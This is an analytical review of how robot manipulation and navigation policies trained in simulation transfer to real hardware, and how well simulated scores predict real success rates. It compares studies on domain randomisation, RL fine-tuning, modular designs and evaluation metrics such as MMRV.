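Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026), in *One Phase Is Enough*, transferred simulation-trained policies to a real robot for three tasks with a single arm. They calibrated the simulated camera and motors against the real ones, then varied the camera position around its calibrated value and randomised friction, lighting and textures. They compared two ways of training the policy. In the usual two-phase method, a teacher policy learns by RL with access to objects' exact positions, and a student policy that sees only images learns to copy it. Their own method,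 DRIFT, trains the image-based policy directly by RL, on top of a fixed, pretrained vision network.

One of the tasks was to insert a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance. In simulation, DRIFT succeeded about 82% of the time and the student about 79%. On the real arm, DRIFT succeeded 66.7% of the time and the student 23.3%. Two policies from the same simulator can therefore lose very different amounts of performance on a real robot, so calibration and randomisation don't determine the loss by themselves.

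Harder tests in simulation partly predicted the real results. When Marangola and colleagues made objects heavier, shifted the camera view, moved the goals and pushed the arm, the students lost about 42% of their success in simulation and the DRIFT policies about 14%. Each real result comes from only 20 or 30 attempts, and the researchers chose which trained version to test using five real attempts per candidate. Even so, the difference on the peg task is too large to attribute to chance.

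### More than 10,000 real trials

Jin and colleagues measured how much each of these techniques contributes. Their robot has two arms and one forward-facing camera. Its five tasks are to stack two bowls, strike a block with a hammer, pick up two bottles (one with each arm), tap a bell, and put an empty cup on a coaster. The policy is OpenVLA-OFT, a faster version of OpenVLA that predicts several actions at once. For each task and training setting, the researchers generated 100 simulated demonstrations, and they used no real data for training.

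The number of training steps depended on the task's length, so they apparently trained a separate policy for each task, though they never state this outright. If so, the results show how well policies cope with the real world on tasks they were trained for, but not whether one policy can take on a new goal.

Each policy ran 260 real trials per task, or 520 for the cup task. Of the 260, 20 used a plain base condition with a white background. The other 240 were split equally among changed table textures, changed lighting, two to eight distracting objects on the table, and different versions of the task's objects. These changes are on the first two rungs of the ladder of related tasks.

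The first experiments used SFT and randomised one aspect of the simulator at a time. The averages below are calculated from the study's figures and weight the five tasks equally.

| Varied during training | Range | Mean real success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7.2% |
| Distracting objects | 731 possible objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | Colour, type, intensity, position | 12.9% |
| Background | 11,000 textures | 15.4% |
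| Camera position | Up to 1 cm | 20.8% |
| Table height | Up to 3 cm either way | 26.6% |
| All five | As above | 37.8% |

Moving the simulated table by up to 3 cm helped the real robot more than using a library of 11,000 textures, even though the real tests deliberately changed the background, lighting and clutter but not the table's height. Jin and colleagues think that spatial variation strengthens the connection between what the policy sees and how it moves. One plausible mechanism is that a policy trained with the table always at the same height can learn to lower the gripper by a fixed distance and hardly use the image, so a small error in the real set-up makes it miss. Adding visual randomisation to spatial randomisation still helped, and varying everything worked best.

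How often the simulator changes the scene also affects success on the real robot. Changing the camera position at every simulation step instead of once per rollout raised the mean real success rate from 20.8% to 26.7%. Changing the background at every step raised it from 15.4% to 21.0%, but changing the lighting that often made almost no difference. The researchers didn't try this with table height, because moving the table while the robot is reaching for something changes the task itself.

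### Better images and better physics

Jin and colleagues then kept all five kinds of randomisation and varied the quality of the rendering. The lowest setting did not use ray tracing, a technique that follows the paths of light through the scene. The medium setting used it, and the highest traced more and longer paths and removed the resulting graininess. Averaged over the five tasks, the success rate on the real robot was about 15% at the lowest setting, 30% at the medium and 38% at the highest.

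Jin and colleagues describe the improvement beyond the medium setting as marginal, but their trial counts don't fully support this. Although returns diminish on average, success on the cup task rose from 23% at the medium setting to 41% at the highest. A developer who stopped at medium quality could therefore lose a lot on a particular task.

To test how much physical realism matters, the researchers deliberately made the training physics unrealistic. They cut friction from 0.5 to 0.001, reduced gravity from 9.81 to 0.05 m/s² and made objects slightly bouncy. Mean success on the real robot fell from 38% to 30%, a smaller loss than poor rendering caused, and they conclude that visual quality matters more. This may hold for SFT, in which the policy copies movements that someone else planned. A policy trained with RL discovers its movements by trying them in the simulator, so unrealistic physics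 could reduce its success much more, but the experiment didn't include RL.

How much accurate physics matters also depends on the task. *High-Fidelity Simulated Data Generation for Real-World Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation Learning* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which policies learned from 50 demonstrations with physically implausible properties. On two tasks that depend heavily on contact, real-world success fell from 85% to 51% for wiping and from 69% to 54% for picking up and placing a soft object.

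### What RL added

For the RL experiments, Jin and colleagues changed the model so that it output actions as tokens, retrained it with SFT in an unvaried simulator, and then continued with RL. Their algorithm runs a group of eight rollouts from the same starting point and scores each against the group:

advantage of rollout i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's returns) / standard deviation of the group's returns.

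Training then makes a rollout's actions more or less likely according to this score, much as PPO does. The algorithm discards groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails, because they give the policy nothing to learn from.

| Task | SFT: simulated | SFT: real | With RL: simulated | With RL: real | With RL and randomisation: simulated | With RL and randomisation: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
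| Stack two bowls | 33% | 21.2% | 60% | 59.2% | 68% | 64.6% |
| Place a cup | 23% | 6.8% | 65% | 34.8% | 87% | 51.4% |
| Tap a bell | 11% | 0% | 42% | 36.9% | 60% | 50.8% |
| Pick up two bottles | 10% | 0% | 48% | 26.5% | 67% | 30.8% |
| Strike with a hammer | 15% | 0% | 52% | 9.6% | 72% | 16.2% |
| Mean | 18.4% | 5.6% | 53.4% | 33.4% | 70.8% | 42.8% |

RL in an unvaried simulator raised the mean real-world success rate from 5.6% to 33.4%. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that RL helps most when the arm or the objects are out of their expected positions, since a real arm constantly drifts slightly off course.

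The jump from 5.6% exaggerates RL's contribution because it starts from SFT without any randomisation. SFT with all five kinds of randomisation reached 37.8% without RL, only five percentage points below the full recipe's 42.8%. This comparison is also approximate, because the two models produce actions differently, but a developer who already randomises thoroughly should probably expect a modest gain from RL rather than a sixfold one.

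### Why some tasks transfer and others don't

The simulator ranked the three recipes correctly on every task, although their performance differs so much that ranking them is easy. It was much worse at predicting which tasks would go well. With RL and randomisation, hammering had the second-best score in simulation and the worst on the real robot.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. If d is the difference between a task's simulated rank and its real rank, the squared differences for the five tasks add up to 18, so

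ρ = 1 − 6 × 18 / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.1.

This result is calculated from the table above, not reported by Jin and colleagues, and it needs a lot of caution. It covers only five tasks, and the same calculation for the SFT policies with all five kinds of randomisation gives 0.7. The test conditions also differed, since the simulated tests changed the table height and camera position and the real ones did not. But chance in the real trials can't explain the result for hammering. The robot succeeded in 42 of 260 trials, which would be practically impossible if its true success rate were anywhere near 72%.

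A smaller experiment found a similar pattern. *DyGRO-VLA* (2026) tested four of the same tasks with 20 real trials each. An OpenVLA-OFT policy trained with RL scored 92% in simulation and 90% in reality at stacking bowls, but 71.9% in simulation and 30% in reality at hammering. This is some evidence that the larger study's result wasn't a fluke, though the two studies share authors and use the same benchmark.

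Difficult visual conditions explain part of the problem with hammering. With distracting objects on the table, the robot succeeded in 1 of 60 trials. But even in the plain base condition it succeeded in only 5 of 20, compared with 16 of 20 for the bowls. Something about the task itself seems to transfer badly, and contact is an obvious possible cause. The spoiled-physics experiment is a rough check on this, because when the policy learns from false physics, success should fall more on a task that depends on contact.

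| Task | Real success, normal training physics | Real success, spoiled training physics | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike with a hammer | 12% | 3% | 77% |
| Pick up two bottles | 24% | 12% | 50% |
| Tap a bell | 50% | 40% | 19% |
| Place a cup | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Stack two bowls | 63% | 59% | 6% |

Hammering and picking up bottles lost the most here and also kept the smallest share of their simulated success under the full recipe. Bowl stacking lost the least and kept the largest share. The explanation that follows is an inference from this pattern, and Jin and colleagues did not test it directly.

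To use a hammer, the robot has to grip the handle firmly enough that it doesn't turn during the swing, and then hit a small target. If the head is 20 cm from the grip, an error of 5 degrees in the angle of the handle moves the head by about 1.7 cm. The blow also involves the kind of impact that Acosta and colleagues found hard to simulate when objects bounce. Stacking bowls tolerates much more error, because a bowl that lands slightly off-centre tends to slide into the one below. The bottle task requires two successful grasps in the same attempt. If the grasps are independent, a fall in each grasp's success rate from 82% to 55% would lower the pair's success rate from 67% to about 30%.

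The cup task lost 36 percentage points between simulation and reality, but making the simulated physics less accurate hardly affected it. Precision may explain the drop better than physics does, since the cup has to land on a coaster and a small error in judging its position is enough to miss. The cup task also gained more than any other from the highest rendering quality, which suggests that perception also played a part.

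Choosing between these explanations would require a record of whether each failed attempt went wrong at the grasp, during the swing or at impact. This record would also be valuable for safety, because a hammer that flies out of the gripper is far more dangerous than one that taps the table beside the block.

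## How far does transfer reach to new objects, tools and buildings?

Jin and colleagues changed the lighting, the clutter and the objects, but tested each policy on the kind of task it was trained on. Several projects from 2026 tested robots with unfamiliar tools, in unfamiliar rooms and on new tasks, without further training on the real robot.

Their designs have something in common. They don't try to make the simulator match the world in every respect, but limit what the learned part of the robot receives and controls, so that fewer of the differences can affect it. Suppose that x is everything the sensors record and z = φ(x) is the part or summary of it that reaches the policy. Domain randomisation needs a simulator that can produce every real x. If the policy acts only on z, the condition weakens to

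supp(p_real(z)) ⊆ supp(p_sim(z)),

which is easier to meet when φ removes the things that simulators get wrong. (This extends Jin and colleagues' condition, and the newer projects don't state it themselves.) There are two costs. The software that computes φ has to work on the real robot, and the policy can't react to anything that φ leaves out.

### New tools

In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a single policy for an arm and a five-fingered hand, which have 29 joints between them. Their simulator generated random objects, each with a handle and a head shaped like boxes or rounded cylinders. The policy earned reward for picking up the object and moving it to a series of random poses (positions and orientations). To give the real robot a new task, a person demonstrates it on video. Vision software extracts the tool's path, and the policy has to bring the tool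 to each pose along that path.

The policy's inputs describe the robot's joints, the tool's current pose, the size of a box around the handle, and the next goal pose, but include no images. On the real robot, pretrained vision models estimate the tool's pose from a depth camera, so the colour of a handle or the pattern of a tablecloth matters only if it makes those estimates less accurate. The goal pose changes constantly during training, so the policy can't earn much reward by ignoring it, which it could have done in Liu and colleagues' one-object scenes.

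Kedia and colleagues tested 12 real tools on two movements each, with five attempts per movement, or 120 rollouts in all. They report "task progress", which is the share of goal poses that the tool reached to within 2 cm. It averaged about 79% over the 24 tasks. They also list every rollout, so readers can count how often the tool reached all of its goal poses.

| Tool | Mean task progress | Rollouts that reached every pose |
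|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Hammer | 89% | 13 of 20 |
| Marker | 79% | 14 of 20 |
| Spatula | 76% | 9 of 20 |
| Brush | 74% | 10 of 20 |
| Screwdriver | 58% | 4 of 20 |
| All | 79% | 70 of 120 |

By the stricter count, the policy succeeded 58% of the time. Erasers, which the hand doesn't need to turn, account for 20 of the 70 successes. This is still impressive for a policy that never trained on any of these tools or movements. In simulation, it also matched six specialist policies, each on the single tool and movement that specialist had trained on. The specialists did much worse when either the tool or the movement changed.

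The hammer results can't be compared directly with Jin and colleagues' much lower 16%, because the two studies measured different things. Kedia and colleagues checked the path of the hammer, not whether it drove in a nail, and they warn that following the path doesn't guarantee that the tool does its job, especially when the forces are high. Their policy completed 9 of 10 rollouts with a 3D-printed model hammer that weighed 36 g, and 4 of 10 with a 331 g rubber mallet.

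In these trials, 44% of failures happened because the vision software lost track of the tool, and another 35% were drops. The policy also has no information about its surroundings, which Kedia and colleagues expect could lead to collisions in cluttered scenes. If someone put a hand between the brush and its next goal pose, the hand would not affect the policy's inputs until it touched the brush or blocked the camera.

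A design can also keep the physics of contact out of the learned policy. In *Where to Touch, How to Contact*, Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained an RL policy that only chooses where to touch an object and what the touch should achieve. A conventional controller then plans the movements using a physics model, updating the plan about 100 times per second. The policy trained on six letter-shaped blocks. On the real robot, the system pushed those letters to their targets in all 60 attempts, and six unfamiliar letters in 57 of 60.

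By contrast, a policy that learned to output the movements directly succeeded at pushing a real T-shaped block 35% of the time, down from about 83% in a simplified simulation. For the better result, Xie and colleagues calibrated a few of the controller's parameters, such as masses and stiffnesses, to the real hardware. The unfamiliar letters differed from the training letters only in shape, a much smaller change than swapping a brush for a screwdriver.

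### New rooms

A robot that has to cross a room to reach an object needs more than the object's pose, so its policy usually has to use camera images. In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk up to a bowl and grasp it. They began with SFT on 150,000 demonstrations from a scripted program, in roughly as many simulated indoor scenes. They then used RL with a reward of 1 for a successful fetch and 0 otherwise.

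A pretrained vision network, or encoder, converts the images into numerical features. Its weights are frozen so that training cannot adapt it to the quirks of simulated images. The policy sets the walking speed and body height, and a separate pretrained controller moves the legs to match. This controller also stays fixed, and the same one runs in the simulator and on the robot.

The researchers tested each policy on grasping alone, starting next to the bowl, and on the full fetch. They also replaced the DINOv3 encoder with SigLIP and, in a separate test, made the policy output absolute joint positions instead of changes from the current ones.

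| Policy | Grasp, simulated | Grasp, real | Full fetch, simulated | Full fetch, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, SFT and RL | 79% | 77.2% | 83% | 73.3% |
| DINOv3, SFT only | 75% | 72.7% | 67% | 56.7% |
| SigLIP, SFT only | 58% | 8.3% | 42% | 0% |
| DINOv3 with absolute positions, SFT only | 62% | 16.7% | 45% | 0% |

The final policy fetched the bowl in 22 of 30 attempts in real scenes it had never encountered. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50,000 to 150,000 had not helped, as both gave a 67% success rate in simulation. RL then raised the success rate by 16 percentage points in simulation and 17 on the real robot. The improvement on the real robot, from 17 successes to 22, could be chance, but the simulated result makes it more believable.

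The encoder comparison should worry anyone who relies on simulated scores. Changing to SigLIP lowered grasping success by 17 points in simulation and 64 points on the real robot. The simulator ranked the two encoders correctly, but a developer who looked only at the simulated score would have expected the SigLIP policy to grasp the bowl about 58% of the time. On the real robot it succeeded once in 12 attempts, which is very hard to reconcile with a true success rate that high, even with such a small sample.

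Rayyan and colleagues attribute the difference to DINOv3's stronger geometric features. That can't be the whole explanation, because the main policy in *MolmoB0T* (2026), a project from the Allen Institute for AI, also uses a frozen SigLIP encoder and transfers well. Its encoder is part of a larger vision-language model, and the researchers used more data and randomly distorted the training images. Any of these could explain the better transfer. A developer therefore can't assume that an encoder that worked well in someone else's robot will work as well in their own.

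*MolmoB0T* trains its policies by SFT rather than RL, on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations that scripted planners produced for two robots. The main real-world test took place in a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, across two institutions. In each room, a single arm attempted ten pick-and-place tasks three times each, for a total of 120 trials per policy. The main policy succeeded in 95 trials (79.2%), while a version of π0.5 trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data succeeded in 39.2%.

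This is probably the best evidence so far that simulated data alone can produce a policy that works in several new rooms. Room averages ranged from 70% in the kitchen and office to 90% in the workroom, and some tasks were much less reliable. In the kitchen, the policy put a mug in a brown bowl in all six standard attempts. When the researchers put all four of the kitchen's objects on the table and asked for the mug, it failed all six attempts, three of which used the same brown bowl. Clutter isn't always a problem, since the policy succeeded in all six cluttered attempts in the bedroom. But the kitchen failures resemble the trouble that Chen and colleagues' policies had with a second object.

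*MolmoB0T* varied the number of simulated houses used in training while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000, and found little effect on success in simulation or the real world. More demonstrations did help. The real-world part of the experiment took place in one room, with 30 attempts per policy, so it gives little evidence about whether training in more houses would help a robot cope with many different buildings.

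New objects may also be harder than the headline results suggest. FetchMan's target was always a bowl. Rayyan and colleagues note that *MolmoB0T* reports 100% success on bowls but only 66.8% on a diverse set of objects. Their own policy for many kinds of object reached 62% in simulation, compared with 83% for bowls alone. They found it noticeably less robust on the real robot, though they did not measure a success rate there.

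### New tasks from a library of skills

*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) transfers a library of written skills (advice and code templates) instead of a trained network. A large language model controls the robot by writing programs from a fixed set of commands for observing the scene and moving the arm. During training in simulation, the model attempts tasks and proposes additions to the library. A second language-model agent diagnoses failures using information from the simulator that a real robot wouldn't have, and a third accepts an addition only if it helps in further tests. The language model's weights never change, so this is neither SFT nor RL fine-tuning.

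The commands are the same in the simulator and the real world, but the software behind them differs because the real robot has its own perception, calibration and motor control. The reality gap remains, but the engineers who write the real robot's software are now responsible for most of it.

He and colleagues ran 20 attempts per task on a real arm, with and without the library. The language model was GPT-6 Astra in both cases.

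| Real task | No learned skills | Full library |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object in a container | 40% | 95% |
| Sort objects by colour or type | 35% | 85% |
| Arrange numbered cubes into an equation | 35% | 85% |
| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 0% | 50% |
| Mean | 27.5% | 78.75% |

The model and the commands were the same in both conditions, so the library very likely accounts for the improvement. The library has two levels, one for local skills such as grasping and one for combining them into longer tasks. With only the local skills, the mean was 56.25% and the robot never completed the drawer task.

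On long simulated tasks that were not in its training set, the system succeeded 76.0% of the time when the researchers changed the instruction but only 36.5% when they moved the objects. VLAs trained with RL show nearly the reverse pattern, adapting well to moved objects but having trouble with new goals. He and colleagues found that a VLA had tighter control when placing objects in narrow spaces, and they plan to let the language model call such policies as tools. A combined system might be able to follow a request to put the plates in the sink and do so without chipping them, but nobody has shown this yet.

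### Homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet et al., 2022) tested transfer to whole homes more directly. A robot had to find named kinds of object in six unfamiliar homes without being given a map. A policy trained in simulation to turn images directly into movements succeeded 77% of the time in simulation but only 23% in the homes. A modular system succeeded 90% of the time in the homes. It built a map marked with the objects it recognised, and a learned policy used the map to decide where to explore. As in SimToolReal, the part trained in simulation did not have to interpret raw images.

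Gervet and colleagues attributed the end-to-end policy's sharp drop in performance mainly to the difference between simulated and real images. They also found that the robots tended to fail for different reasons in simulation and in reality. A developer who fixes the most common simulated failures may therefore leave the most common real ones unfixed.

Developers have since trained general-purpose navigation policies on large amounts of simulated data, and FetchMan shows that a policy can now turn images into walking commands in unfamiliar scenes with reasonable success. However, its task was easier in an important way, because the robot always started with the bowl in view during training. With this training and no memory of earlier images, the policy isn't designed to search a flat for something in another room.

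*MolmoB0T* reports a separate policy for opening doors with a wheeled, two-armed robot. The policy opened 77.7% of doors in simulation. In nine real trials with three doors, it grasped the handle four times and opened the door twice. Hardware faults affected five of the trials, including both successes, and partly explain the low score. But two other trials ended when the robot's base collided with something, and the policy also had difficulty with handles on the right-hand side, which were rare in its training data.

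### Warehouses

None of the manipulation results above come from a working warehouse. When commercial robots have been trained in simulation, it has often been for walking. Rayyan and colleagues describe simulation as the standard setting for training humanoids to walk. Walking is easier to simulate than handling objects, because contact is mostly between the feet and the floor and the policy usually doesn't need images.

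Agility Robotics, whose two-legged robot Digit carries totes in warehouses, said in 2025 that it had trained a whole-body controller for Digit in simulation and transferred it without real-world training. The controller keeps the robot balanced and moves its body and arms towards targets that other software provides. The company's account covers only this controller. When a company says that it trained a warehouse robot in simulation, it may mean the balance and gait, and not the system that recognises totes or detects people.

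A safety case has to specify which part of the system learned in simulation and how the parts work together. FetchMan's policy, for example, cannot change how its walking controller behaves. Rayyan and colleagues note that the robot can't brace itself against a heavy object or recover from a disturbance too large for the controller. It could therefore fail when handling a full tote or after colliding with a trolley, even if the walking controller and the grasping policy had each passed their own tests.

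### What the trials leave out

These tests were short. In *MolmoB0T*'s pick-and-place trials, an attempt could last at most 900 steps at 15 steps per second, or one minute. All 120 attempts with the main policy therefore add up to at most two hours of operation, which a warehouse robot could exceed in a single morning. Short trials that each start fresh also can't show whether small errors build up over a shift, such as a slightly misplaced tote that gets in the way of the next one.

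Wear is missing for the same reason. None of these studies ran a robot long enough to show what happens when, for example, a gripper pad becomes smooth after 50,000 grasps. *MolmoB0T* acknowledges that reliable deployment may need data from the place where the robot will work and from its failures there.

The studies also don't measure how the robots behave around bystanders. They report reached poses, grasped bowls and completed tasks, but no violation rates. *MolmoB0T* does count a pick-and-place trial as a failure if the robot behaves unsafely before it succeeds, for instance by hitting something at high speed. But the published results don't separate these failures from harmless ones, so they don't show whether any of the main policy's 25 failed trials included a collision that would have injured a person standing there. Even if the paper had reported zero collisions in 120 trials, that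 would be too few trials to show that collisions are rare.

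## Can a simulated score stand in for a real one?

Developers also use simulators to test policies, including policies that never trained in one, mainly because real-world testing takes so much work. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that a full evaluation of OpenVLA took more than 2,500 real rollouts and over 100 hours of human labour. A developer with twenty versions of a table-clearing policy can't practically repeat that for each one, but could test them all in a simulator. Whether the simulated results are good enough depends on whether the developer wants to know which version is best or how often it will work.

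### Measures of agreement

Suppose the developer tests three versions both ways and gets these invented success rates.

| Version | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% |
| B | 90% | 40% |
| C | 94% | 80% |

The simulator ranks the versions correctly, but its scores are 38 percentage points too high on average. Version B clears the table nine times in ten in simulation but fails more than half the time in reality.

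The Pearson correlation, r, measures how close the pairs of scores come to lying on a straight line. If xᵢ is the simulated score of policy i, yᵢ is its real score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²].

The correlation coefficient r is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and around 0 when there is no linear relationship. In the example, r = 320 / √(104 × 1,400), or about 0.84. Adding a constant to every simulated score, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves r unchanged. If the simulated scores had been 3%, 4% and 8%, r would have been exactly 1.

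Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order, is 1 here. Its weakness is that it treats all ranking mistakes alike. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by how much it matters in reality. For policies i and j with real success rates Rᵢ and Rⱼ,

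V(i, j) = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator orders the pair wrongly, and 0 otherwise;

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ V(i, j).

The MMRV averages the worst ranking mistake involving each of the N policies, so lower is better. If the simulator had swapped A and B, Spearman's correlation would fall to 0.5 and the MMRV would be (0.1 + 0.1 + 0) / 3, or about 0.07. Swapping B and C would also give a Spearman correlation of 0.5, but the MMRV would be about 0.27, because a developer who trusted that ranking would choose a policy that works half as often as the best one.

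All three measures can be perfect even when every simulated score is badly wrong. To check the scores themselves, a developer has to look at the differences between simulated and real success rates.

### SIMPLER

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real data. They wanted the scenes to be just realistic enough to compare policies, which takes much less work than copying a lab exactly. To match the real robot's movements, they used system identification to set the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints. To match the real scenes visually, they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated robot and objects, projected photographs of real objects onto the simulated ones, and corrected the arm's colours.

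The comparison covered six policies on a Google robot in three groups of tasks: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening and closing drawers. The average correlation (r) between simulated and real scores was 0.92, and the average ranking error (MMRV) was 0.056. With a wide range of randomised scenes in place of the matched ones, r fell to 0.78 and MMRV rose to 0.143. Randomising the simulator's appearance can help when training a policy, but here it made the test less accurate. A less demanding alternative, which measures how closely a policy's actions match recorded demonstrations, did much worse, with an average r of 0.31.

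Making a scene partly realistic did not always help. In a comparison of three policies on the drawer tasks, the MMRV was 0.087 with no visual matching, 0.142 when the background and drawer matched but the arm did not, and 0.050 when the arm matched too. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between parts of the image confuse the policies. Three policies are too few to establish this, but the result is a reason not to assume that each improvement in realism makes a simulator a better test.

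SIMPLER also correctly predicted a policy's sensitivity to the arm's appearance. The policy, Octo-Base, scored 0% with the simulated arm's original colours and 29.3% with one of the corrected versions, whereas another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the change. When Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base was again the more sensitive of the two. A simulator can therefore reveal a real weakness before anyone has looked for it on hardware, but Octo-Base's simulated score also depends heavily on the colours chosen for the simulated arm.

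Li and colleagues say that they do not aim to replace real tests. They also limited SIMPLER to mostly rigid objects and fixed cameras, so a table-clearing robot that drives around and handles napkins is outside what they tested.

### The same method with other policies

Zhou and colleagues developed AutoEval, which automates real tests instead of simulating them. A policy attempts a task on a real arm, a fine-tuned vision-language model judges whether it succeeded, and a second policy puts everything back for the next attempt. The researchers compared both AutoEval and SIMPLER with tests run by people, using six policies and 50 rollouts per policy and task.

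They reused SIMPLER's sink-and-basket scene, added the reverse task, and built a new drawer scene by following Li and colleagues' instructions. The correlations and MMRVs below are calculated from the success counts they published for SIMPLER and the human-run tests.

| Task | r | MMRV | Simulator's top policy | Best real policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 0.94 | 0.15 | Open π0 (68% simulated, 48% real) | OpenVLA (80%) |
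| Close a drawer | 0.27 | 0.46 | SuSIE (82% simulated, 26% real) | MiniVLA (98%) |
| Move an aubergine to the basket | 0.13 | 0.22 | Open π0 (90% simulated, 14% real) | MiniVLA (76%) |
| Move an aubergine to the sink | 0.85 | 0.00 | Open π0 (12% simulated, 94% real) | Open π0 (94%) |

The last row is a real version of the three-policy example. Its MMRV is perfect and its r is high, but the simulated score for Open π0, an open-source reproduction of π0, is 82 points too low, with 6 successes in 50 simulated attempts and 47 in 50 real ones. When the aubergine had to go the other way, the simulated score was 76 points too high, with 45 successes in simulation and 7 in reality. No single adjustment up or down could correct both scores, even though the policy and the scene are the same.

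Choosing the best policy was also harder than the correlations suggest. For opening a drawer, r is 0.94, but a developer who picked the policy that scored highest in simulation would have got one that works 48% of the time, while the best policy works 80% of the time. The correlation is high mainly because three of the six policies almost never opened the drawer, either in simulation or in reality. Including some very bad policies in a test set makes any simulator look better at ranking.

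Simulated scores were much less accurate for closing the same drawer. OpenVLA closed it in 2 of 50 simulated attempts and 46 of 50 real ones, while SuSIE did far better in simulation than in reality. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences between the simulator and the real world affect some policies more than others, making SIMPLER's effectiveness "policy dependent".

Part of the problem may be how they used SIMPLER. The drawer scene was new, and the real sink, though it closely resembled the one in SIMPLER, was not the sink Li and colleagues had originally matched. This is a fair defence of SIMPLER, but it is little help to developers, who will also be testing new policies in scenes that somebody else built or nobody has checked.

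### Three simulators against the same real trials

In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) built a simulator for DROID, a widely used single-arm research set-up. They tuned 14 parameters of the simulated joints by replaying three real movements, and modelled a lab scene that was new to the policies. They ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated rollouts, covering three VLAs, seven tasks and five kinds of change. The real and simulated scores correlated strongly and were generally close, which is a better result than a correct ranking alone.

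However, their scores measure progress through a task. For putting an object in a container, the robot earns 0.2 for each of five stages: reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, bringing it close, and getting it inside. A policy that always drops the cup just short of the rack averages 0.8, and so does one that racks four cups out of five and doesn't move for the fifth. Simulated and real scores can therefore match even when the robot finishes the task more often in one setting than in the other.

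*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares REALM, SIMPLER and a third simulator, VLA-Arena, with one set of real trials. The researchers tested five VLAs on nine tabletop tasks with a DROID arm, varying the scene's appearance, the layout, the instruction's wording, and the object. The comparison uses the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real rankings.

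| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Layout | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Wording | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| New object | 0.5 | – | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.575 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

REALM had the best average, but SIMPLER did best when the appearance changed and VLA-Arena did best when the wording changed. SIMPLER's average Pearson correlation was 0.40, compared with the 0.92 that Li and colleagues reported for their Google robot. The robot, policies and tasks all differed between the two studies, so the comparison can't show which caused the drop.

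These figures are also very uncertain. Each policy made only five real attempts per task for each type of change, or about 45 across the nine tasks. If two policies each succeed about half the time, their measured success rates will typically differ by roughly 10 percentage points by chance, easily enough to swap their ranks. With only five policies, a simulator that ranked them at random would get a Spearman correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The paper warns against treating its results as a definitive ranking of simulators.

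It also compares the weaknesses each simulator exposes with those seen in the real world. On the real robot, new objects lowered performance the most, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this pattern. In VLA-Arena, new layouts lowered performance by far the most and new objects had much less effect, so a developer who relied on it would probably work on the wrong problem.

Two further experiments help to distinguish the policies' ranking from their success rates. The researchers replaced the banana in one of REALM's tasks with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog, and briefly fine-tuned the policies on each. The success rates changed, but the ranking stayed the same. In the other experiment, fine-tuning the policies on a few simulated demonstrations before testing them in REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.7 to 0.875, even though some policies became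 worse at some tasks. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the policies' weaknesses in simulation matched their real ones less well than without fine-tuning, probably because the policies had overfitted to the simulator.

How well simulated and real scores agree depends partly on how the tester prepares the policy. If the robot then runs the original network in the kitchen, the simulated score comes from a slightly different policy.

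### Testing in generated video

World models, which predict what the camera would see after each action, can replace a conventional simulator in testing as well as in training. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team, describes a version of the company's Veo 2 model fine-tuned on robot data. The model generates images for all four of the robot's cameras, and people judge whether each eight-second attempt succeeded.

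To test an unfamiliar object, the team used an image editor to add an item such as a pink brush to a photograph of the table, and Veo generated the rest of the simulation. This could be a big advantage in homes, which contain far more kinds of object than any team can model by hand.

The team checked the method with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of its policy on a two-armed robot. In familiar conditions, the video model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. The team then took its best version and changed the background, added small or large distracting objects, or asked for an unfamiliar object. The model correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt performance the most and distractors the least, with an r of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. Its predicted success rates were again too low.

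The versions were harder to compare on tasks with an unfamiliar object, because all of them did badly. The videos were still useful because they showed that the policy often failed by reaching for a familiar object instead of the requested one, such as a banana instead of the brush. A developer could respond by collecting more varied training data.

These are a company's results for its own policies in its own video model, and the familiar scenes resembled the data used to train both. A video model also has no explicit laws of physics. Sedlacek and colleagues point out that such models lack a conventional simulator's guarantees about physics and its precise control over properties such as an object's mass. For example, a developer can't test the effect of a heavier tote by simply changing its mass setting from 10 kilograms to 15.

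### What a correlation is a fact about

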